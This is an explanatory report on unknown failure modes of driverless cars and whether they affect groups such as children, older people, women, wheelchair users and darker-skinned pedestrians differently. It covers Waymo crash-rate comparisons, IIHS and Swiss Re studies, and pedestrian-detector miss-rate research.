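# Unknown failure modes of driverless cars and how they differ between groups of people

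## How a driverless car drives, and what counts as an unknown failure

A driverless car does all of its own driving, with no person at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system, or ADS. Most driverless cars in service are taxis that passengers order through a phone app. People disagree about how often these cars crash compared with human drivers, and about whether they harm some people, such as children or wheelchair users, more than others. Both questions are harder to settle because some of the ways the cars fail were discovered only after they were already carrying passengers.

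The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the work is left to a human. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in. Tesla sells its "Full Self-Driving" feature to car owners as this kind of driver assistance. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the level of the driverless taxis, no person has to be ready to take over, so the ADS must handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but no company has built one.

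A Level 4 car is confined to its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times in which its developer designed it to drive. This domain can shrink suddenly, as it did on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the operator Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that several of the cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to operate on city streets.

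The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 affects what we can learn from crash figures. If the software in a Level 2 driver-assistance car misses a pedestrian, the driver may brake and nobody hears of the mistake. Crash figures for such cars reflect the driver and the software working together, so we can learn little from them about how the software would do alone.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It operates in 15 US cities (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026) and gives more than half a million rides a week. Its cars drive 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), though state data show that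 nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese service, was in 30 cities by October, though it was still testing in London and Hong Kong. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). Its rival Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). A third Chinese company, WeRide, had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries at the end of July (虎嗅网, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*, 2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also offer robotaxi rides in the United States.

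### From sensor to brake

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car let a passenger out in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Five cars were queued in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, into the path of the Waymo. The car braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives these details. The agency has yet to determine the probable cause. The collision shows what an automated driving system (ADS) has to do, and where a person's body or behaviour can interfere with that.

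A driverless car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras supply colour and fine detail. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves. It gives less detail, but it measures speed directly and works in rain and darkness. Developers use different combinations of sensors, and Tesla relies on cameras. A small person stays out of view longer behind parked cars and, at a given distance, returns fewer lidar points than a large one. But a Suburban is over six feet tall, so it would have hidden most adults too.

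The software then has to find the people in the data. A pedestrian detector is a neural network trained on labelled images. It draws a box around each region that resembles a person and gives it a score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold means the detector misses fewer people, but the car brakes more often for people who are not there. A wheelchair user has a lower, wider outline than someone on foot, so if the training images included few wheelchairs, the score may fall below the threshold. The car may still avoid a collision, because lidar can still register something solid in the road and the car should avoid solid objects whatever they are. But the software then lacks the information that this object may start to move.

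Tracking software links the boxes around a person from one frame to the next, many times a second, to estimate the person's position and velocity. It can't estimate velocity from one box and can do so only roughly from a few, so its first estimates are poor for anyone who appears suddenly. When people move with an aid or a companion, the software may also switch between treating the pair as one object and as two. If it does this with a woman pushing a wheelchair, each switch can discard part of the history it uses to estimate her speed.

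The software uses the track to predict where the person will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The prediction model is trained on recorded traffic, so it works best for people who move as most people do. Someone with Parkinson's disease may freeze while crossing, and a model trained on few such cases can wrongly predict that the person is waiting for the car to pass.

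Planning turns those predictions into a path and a speed for the car, balancing progress against the chance of a collision. The safety margins it uses depend on assumptions about people. A gap that gives a brisk adult time to clear the lane may be too short for an 80-year-old man with a walking stick. Planning is also the only step that can protect a pedestrian the sensors haven't yet detected. For example, a developer can make the car slow down beside any queue of vehicles outside a school at half past eight, because a child may step out from between them.

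Then the car brakes. At 17 mph it travels 25 feet every second, so a half-second delay in any earlier step means it starts braking about 12 feet further on. The girl in Santa Monica came from the car's left and was hit near the right-hand end of its front, so she had almost got across. If she had suddenly stopped or turned back, as a startled child may, she would have disrupted any braking plan that assumed she would keep going.

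The last resource is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice but does not steer the car. In the Santa Monica case, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to move to the kerb. Remote assistance is slow, and suits a car that has stopped and has no acceptable plan for going on. It also depends on the software detecting that its output is uncertain. If the detector labels a crouching road worker as a traffic cone with a high confidence score, the car does not request help and nobody checks the image.

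Some developers now train one large network to do several of these steps together, which makes it harder to tell where an error began. The failures described here involving wheelchairs, walking sticks or a freezing gait are possible ones, and how often they occur in real systems has to be measured.

### Harm without a broken part

Engineers have long had methods for handling breakdowns such as a cracked sensor or a failed chip, and the standard ISO 26262 covers such faults in a car's electronics. The failures described above can happen when nothing has broken. A detector that scores a wheelchair user too low may be running exactly the code its developers wrote, on working hardware. The flaw is in its design or in the images they trained it on.

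A separate standard, ISO 21448 ("Safety of the intended functionality"), covers the risk that remains when every part works as specified but the design is inadequate for a situation on the road, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It classifies the situations a car may meet by whether the developer knows of them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
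|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | An adult walks over a marked crossing in daylight, and the car stops. | Low sun blinds the cameras. The developer has measured the effect and has the car slow down. |
| **Unknown to the developer** | A man crosses in a carnival costume that nobody tested, and the car stops anyway. | A child rides past lying flat on a skateboard. Nobody tested this, and the car does not brake. |

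The developer's task is to reduce the number of situations in the hazardous column. Analysis and testing move situations from the unknown row at the bottom to the known row at the top, and redesign or a narrower operational design domain then makes the known ones safe. The bottom-right cell is the most difficult because nobody can list what is in it. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developer, so it can include a skateboard that a crossing guard may have seen every afternoon for a year.

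Waymo's freeway problems do not fit the grid neatly. Similar incidents had led to a first restriction in May 2026, Nusca reports. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the state regulator then said that the cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the changes. By the summer, the company knew that construction zones were a hazard but did not know that its fix was incomplete. An unknown failure mode is therefore best defined as a way of going wrong that the developer had not identified, or had wrongly thought fixed, when the vehicle was deployed.

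### Which people, and which number

These failures may or may not affect groups of people equally, and the answer depends partly on which groups one compares. People can be grouped by age, sex, skin tone or disability, by how they use the road (on foot, on a bicycle, in a wheelchair), or by occupation, since road workers and police officers work in the carriageway. Neighbourhood also matters, because street lighting, pavements and the number of passing driverless cars vary between areas. The causes of failure also differ. Skin tone can change how clearly a person stands out in a night-time camera image but has little effect on a radar return. A road worker in a high-visibility jacket may be easy to see and still be at risk because the car has wrongly driven into a closed section of road.

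Three different numbers pass for "the risk" to a group, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

The *miss rate* is the share of people in a set of test images whom the detector fails to mark. It describes one piece of software, usually tested on one image at a time. The *miss-rate gap* is the difference between two groups' miss rates, in percentage points.

The *crash rate per mile* is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Analysts compare it with a human benchmark, the crash rate they estimate for human drivers on comparable roads. Nusca quotes one such comparison, Waymo's statement that its cars have 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. This figure combines crashes involving pedestrians of all ages and abilities.

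The *injury risk per encounter* is the chance that a member of the group comes to harm on an occasion when one of these cars passes close by. For a parent or a wheelchair user this is the number that counts. It is connected with the other two as follows:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × injury risk per encounter

injury risk per encounter = chance of a crash in an encounter × chance that the crash injures

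A group's exposure is its number of encounters per mile. The miss rate appears in neither line. It matters only by changing the chance of a crash, and that effect may be large or negligible.

Suppose that a fleet drives 100 million miles, and that someone has counted every encounter. All the figures are invented.

| | Adults under 65 | Children | Adults over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in test images | 10% | 20% | 8% |
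| Encounters | 10 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Crashes | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| People injured | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Injuries per million encounters | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The detector misses children twice as often as it misses younger adults, yet children are no more likely to be injured in an encounter with a car. This could happen if the extra misses all occurred at long range, where the car still has seconds and dozens more images in which to detect the child. People over 65 have the lowest miss rate in the table and the lowest crash rate per mile, but their risk of injury per encounter is double everyone else's. The cars hit them no more often per encounter, but every collision injures them, compared with half of collisions with other people. Their crash rate per mile is low because the cars seldom encounter them.

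For real fleets, the number of encounters is the hard row to fill in. A crash generates a report, but when a car passes a child safely, the only record is some data in the operator's logs. Without the number of encounters, the last row of the table cannot be filled in.

People currently hold three views about the safety of driverless cars. The first, based on crash rates per mile, is that the driving record already shows a benefit for all road users. The second is that detection software serves some people worse than others. The evidence for this is mostly miss rates from tests in which researchers run pedestrian detectors on labelled images. The third, which concerns the bottom right-hand cell of the grid, is that developers cannot find rare failures by accumulating test miles, so they must instead argue for safety through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the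 system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

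## The view that the driving record already shows a benefit for all road users

Human drivers hit pedestrians because they speed, drink, get tired and look at their phones. A driver reading a message misses the child, the wheelchair user and the tall man in a bright coat, so replacing that driver should protect all three. People who find the driving record persuasive can accept that a pedestrian detector misses some groups more often than others and still hold that those groups are much safer than they were with human drivers. On this view, delaying deployment also leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which early deployment of cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

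Most of the evidence comes from Waymo's cars. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the miles its cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. It takes the crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. It counts every crash with a reported injury to anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles.

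The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars and the total mileage includes both cars' miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

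Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Then it corrects for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, which means that each recorded one stands for roughly 1.47 real ones. After these steps the benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo:

reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

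Without the under-reporting correction the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The correction enlarges the result but doesn't create it.

The last step is to account for chance. A fleet that had seven crashes of one type could have had four or twelve with the same underlying risk. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of risks that fit the count reasonably well. The human benchmark is based on billions of miles, so nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's small counts. The table gives the counts for people outside cars. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, to Waymo's counts and treating the benchmark as fixed.

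| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo's safety researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo (2025) reported that it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer each with cyclists and motorcyclists. The reductions have held up while the mileage grew almost fivefold. The intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if the benchmark were wrong.

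### Which humans, on which streets

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the under-reporting correction. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymos operating without a driver, over about 50 million driverless miles.

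Their benchmark was the plain police-reported rate for whole urban areas. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own, although the two methods give very different injury crash rates for human drivers (1.49 per million miles here, 3.77 in Waymo's comparison). The overall reduction evidently doesn't depend on one way of counting.

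The same study shows very little about the risk to people outside the car. Teoh and colleagues found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, a rate 0.24 times the human one (interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one (0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference.

Waymo's newer counts cover five times as many miles, but the results depend on the benchmark. Waymo expects human drivers to have 93 pedestrian crashes over those 271.3 million miles, or 0.34 per million, while the rate in the IIHS study is 0.084. The under-reporting correction explains part of this gap, and most of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's cars work in dense districts and the IIHS figure includes suburbs. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over the same distance. Waymo's seven pedestrian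 crashes would still be 70% fewer, but the difference between its nine cyclist crashes and the expected 14 could be due to chance. This check is rough because the two studies define their crashes slightly differently. It suggests that the benefit for pedestrians is real even against a benchmark that is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drives, while the benefit for cyclists depends on Waymo having weighted its benchmark about right.

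Another complaint is that the average human is a poor standard. The news site Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar when it covered the IIHS study. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues themselves write that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a deployment "safe". The average local driver is the right comparison for estimating what changes when a robotaxi trip replaces a trip by an ordinary local driver, but a sober and attentive driver is a better one for judging whether the car drives as well as it reasonably could. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its testing, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

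Professional drivers would be another sensible standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven Ubers and other ride-hail cars, using company and state data, but it included only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says that no public data of this kind cover enough places and types of crash.

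The comparison also covers only surface streets in five areas with little snow. It excludes freeways and most of the cities where Waymo now carries passengers, and it can't adjust for time of day. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Finally, many of the cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect of this using the more serious driverless crashes from all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. This is a good reason not to read the 82% reduction as purely a measure of driving skill. But the pedestrian figure doesn't depend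 on whether the car has passengers. Neither does the number of crashes in which an airbag went off, which Waymo says also fell by 82%.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has studied the question using liability claims, the demands for payment that other people make after a crash. Claims have an advantage over police records because people have a financial reason to file them. In a peer-reviewed 2024 study of 3.8 million driverless miles, Swiss Re and Waymo researchers found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims.

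A larger study later covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large (86% and 90%) when the study compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, so having newer cars does not alone explain Waymo's lower claim rates. The results are little help in judging the benefit to pedestrians, because the published totals combine everyone who made a claim.

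The 2024 Swiss Re study is not wholly independent of Waymo either, because three of its six authors also wrote one of Waymo's own crash-rate papers.

### What the crash reports describe

It is reasonable to worry about Waymo's role in producing all this evidence. Waymo selects the method, writes the crash reports and supplies the mileage, and even the IIHS researchers had to use its mileage figures. But it publishes the identifier of every crash it counts, so others can recount them, and NHTSA can punish an operator that leaves something out. Teoh and colleagues cite one such case, the settlement that followed Cruise's failure to report a 2023 crash fully. A car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle threw her into its path.

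Outsiders have also read the reports one by one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 somebody ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the last four the fault was mixed or unclear. The collision with the girl in Santa Monica was the only crash in which a moving Waymo struck someone and might plausibly bear some of the blame.

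Most of the mistakes Understanding AI found were failures to stop in the right place or for the right length of time. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

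Waymo's method excludes that crash from the comparison because nobody touched the Waymo. The same rule applies to human drivers, but if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule excludes some of the harm most typical of driverless cars.

What anyone can learn from these reports is also limited because the operators wrote them. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and checked the results against the points of contact that operators record separately. The contact points showed that the automated car had done the striking in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way. A careful human reader may do better, but would have the same narratives to work from. The general picture still holds when contact points alone are used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every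 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Deaths are too rare to analyse. The human rate in the IIHS study implies about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and Waymo had none in that period. Understanding AI reports that a motorcyclist has since died after running into the back of a turning Waymo and being thrown in front of another car. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man died in Dallas in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo says it has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its figures for the combined category imply about three crashes, against an expected 58.

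### Other operators

This evidence doesn't extend to other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Crash rates for the other companies therefore can't be calculated.

Tesla reported two robotaxi crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from then until mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it redacts its descriptions of the crashes. Zoox reported five injury crashes between August and March, at least two of them with a company operator on board. Neither record gives a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to be included in the IIHS study. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared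 with 16% for Waymo. The difference is small and based on few crashes, but driverless cars do differ between companies.

Even less data is available for China. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, roughly as many as Waymo had driven by the previous autumn. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about robotaxi crashes. News did get out about an incident in April 2026, when Apollo Go cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed.

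### From the average to a small group

If Waymo's cars injure about 90% fewer pedestrians than human drivers would on the same streets, how much can we infer about the risk to a particular group of pedestrians?

For a large group it tells them a lot. Waymo recorded seven pedestrian injury crashes where it expected 93. Even if all seven had involved members of one group, that group's reduction could not be smaller than

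1 − 7 / (93 × the group's share of the expected crashes)

A group that accounts for half of the expected crashes must have seen a reduction of at least 85%. The minimum is 62% for a group that accounts for a fifth of them and 25% for one that accounts for a tenth. A group that accounts for less than about 7.5% could be worse off than before. These minimums treat the counts as exact, and allowing for chance would lower them.

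The overall figure could include a much smaller reduction for a small group, such as wheelchair users. In an invented split of the same totals, human drivers would have injured five wheelchair users and 88 other pedestrians, while Waymo's cars injured three wheelchair users and four others. The reduction would be 40% for wheelchair users and 95% for the others, but Waymo's total would still be seven injuries and the overall reduction 92%.

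Supporters can reply that this is only arithmetic, and that drivers who are drunk or using their phones endanger wheelchair users as much as anyone. That is a good reason to expect driverless cars to bring wheelchair users some benefit. But we can't tell how large the benefit is, because the cars may still have trouble recognising a wheelchair, and seven crashes are far too few to compare one group with another.

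## The view that the software detects some people less reliably than others

Because there are so few crashes to compare, researchers who want an answer sooner test the software on photographs. A few thousand street images contain tens of thousands of pedestrians, and no one is hurt if the software misses one.

These researchers have found that detectors miss some people more often than others, especially children. Such a flaw is worrying even if the cars are safer than human drivers on average, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and has the same weakness, while a distracted driver endangers people on only one street. Operators don't publish their detectors, so the tests described here use research software that works on single camera images, without lidar or radar. The results apply to driverless taxis only to the extent that the companies' own detectors have similar weaknesses.

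### How a test by group works

The researchers start with street images in which someone has already drawn a box around each pedestrian. Annotators label each boxed person with a group, such as "child" or "adult". The detector then draws its own boxes on the same images, without access to the existing boxes or labels.

The two sets of boxes almost never match exactly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as finding someone. Under the usual rule, a person counts as found if the area the two boxes share is more than 50% of the total area they cover together. A box of the right size passes if it is off to one side by less than a third of its width, or less than a seventh under a stricter 75% rule. The researchers then compare the groups' miss rates, each calculated as missed / (missed + found). False alarms are left out because a box around a lamp post, for example, can't be assigned to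 any group of people.

### Age and sex

In a small early test of this kind, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) used the published results of 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs and labelled the 589 people in the photographs himself. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults. Across all 33, the miss rate for children was on average 1.3 times the rate for adults, a gap of about 4 percentage points. (The paper prints "0.04 percentage points", but the ratio makes sense only if 0.04 is a fraction.) Most methods also missed women more often than men, but the differences could be due to chance.

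The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 7% of the people, about 41, were children, and every method was tested on the same ones. A few children in awkward positions could have caused many methods to fail. Most of the methods also predate modern neural networks.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*. The figures below come from a later revised version unless stated otherwise. They used 8,311 images from four collections, three European and one American. Two annotators labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, and a third person settled disagreements. The labelled set contained 19,524 adults and 591 children. The test covered eight detectors, four general ones that look for many kinds of object and four specialised for pedestrians.

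| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | Specialised | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | Specialised | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | Specialised | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
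| PRNet | Specialised | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

This gap is the best-supported finding about who the detectors miss. It is too large to be due to chance, because random variation among 591 children would move a detector's miss rate for children by only about 4 percentage points either way. The gap also appeared in all four image collections and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection.

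A detector with a smaller gap can still be worse for children. CSP has the smallest gap in the table but misses half of the children, while Faster R-CNN has a gap of nearly 21 points and misses about a quarter of them. Brandão found the same pattern in the older methods he studied, where the most accurate one missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best method did.

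The detectors missed more people of every kind at night. The average miss rate rose from 18.8% to 37.7% for adults and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children, so the gap widened from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. This widening is much less certain than the gap itself because, judging from the published percentages, only 71 of the children appeared in night images, too few to establish a change of three points. The gap widened for all four general detectors but narrowed for three of the four specialised ones. It also narrowed in relative terms, since the detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night.

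In daylight, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate (17.2% and 17.3%). At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. Women's shorter average height can't be the only reason, because the height difference is the same in daylight.

### The skin-tone result and its revision

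The well-known claim that driverless cars are worse at detecting people with dark skin goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They took images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, and sorted the pedestrians into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of how skin reacts to sunlight. They then ran eight detectors trained on a different collection and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises more false alarms.

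Under the strict 75% rule, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. Under the usual 50% rule, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4, respectively. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people.

Even the looser boxes may have been due to chance, because this part of the test included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on so few people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. In an appendix, they repeated the test on a larger set of 3,513 people. Under the strict rule, the scores were nearly equal (62.0 and 62.2), and under the usual rule the detectors did better on darker-skinned people (93.2 to 90.7). When they left out people who were partly hidden,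 a 3.5-point gap returned under the strict rule.

Little of this reached the public. Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, announced that the models were "nearly 5 percent less likely to detect" darker-skinned pedestrians. That figure probably comes from a third pair of scores, 59.2 and 54.6, which average the results over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. These averages depend heavily on how tightly the boxes fit.

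The claim seemed to gain strong support in 2023, when the first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points. News reports repeated the figure. In the later version, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 0.44 points, but the difference is not statistically significant.

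The study's tables show where the change came from. An earlier version and the later one both give miss rates for images without rain:

| | Earlier: light skin | Earlier: dark skin | Later: light skin | Later: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Average of all eight | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

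Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original gap, and the results for the other six hardly changed. The tables don't show why the figures for these two fell. Their miss rates for adults in general also fell (from 28% to 10% for YOLOX), so Li and colleagues may have switched to a larger model or different settings. But it would be odd for such a switch to cut YOLOX's miss rate by 30 percentage points for dark-skinned people and by only two for light-skinned people. An error in the original run seems more likely.

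The later result is consistent with the 2019 appendix, which is expected because the two studies are not independent. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, and both studies count 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. Both suggest that darker-skinned people in these images are at no consistent disadvantage under the 50% rule.

Detectors may still differ in ways that the average doesn't show. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. RetinaNet, for example, missed 8.3% of light-skinned people and 4.4% of dark-skinned people. Three of the four specialised detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often, but these differences could be due to chance. Three of the four also missed more than half of the people in each group,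 so their results are weak evidence about the software in a working taxi.

The older claim still appears in research papers. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. In the 2019 tables, 2.8 points is the gap for one detector over all images. At night that detector scored higher on darker-skinned people, though the night images included only 15 of them.

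### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' own experiment tested posture. It avoided small samples by covering 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The images came with the positions of 17 points on each body, such as knees, elbows and eyes, and a record of which ones were hidden, so the researchers could compute each person's posture instead of asking annotators to judge it. For example, they classed someone with straight knees and legs close together as having an aligned stance, which usually means standing still.

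They tested eight detectors, including two versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025, and a third that they had trained further on pedestrians. When they discarded boxes that scored below 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%, with these gaps:

| Missed more often | Compared with | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
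| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 |

The small gap for people seen from the side matters because they are often crossing in front of the car. The gaps for hidden joints are much larger, but they can't be added together, since someone whose ankle is behind a parked car usually has a hidden knee as well.

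People who appear small in the images could have distorted these results, because their postures are harder to measure. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of them. None of the posture gaps changed direction or moved by more than about 1.4 points.

The score at which a tester discards boxes matters much more. When the researchers kept every box, YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of pedestrians, and the gap between standing and walking legs was 4.6 points. When they discarded boxes scoring below 0.75, it missed 51.3% and the gap was 15.7 points. A measured gap therefore applies only to a particular detector at a particular setting, and an outsider can't know which setting a taxi company uses.

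These results bear on children indirectly. The girl whom the Waymo hit in Santa Monica came out from between two queued vehicles, which would hide a child's legs and perhaps the rest of her. Neither study measured how reliably the software detects children hidden in this way, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't sort people by age and Li and colleagues left out people who were substantially hidden.

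### Why detectors miss some people more often

The most obvious explanation for the age gap is size. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away fills as much of the image's height as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If size were the only cause, a detector would first find the child at two-thirds of the distance at which it first finds the adult. Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes than the people they detected, and that children's boxes tended to be smaller than adults'. We would expect this result whether size explained all of the gap or only half of it. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall would distinguish between the two possibilities.

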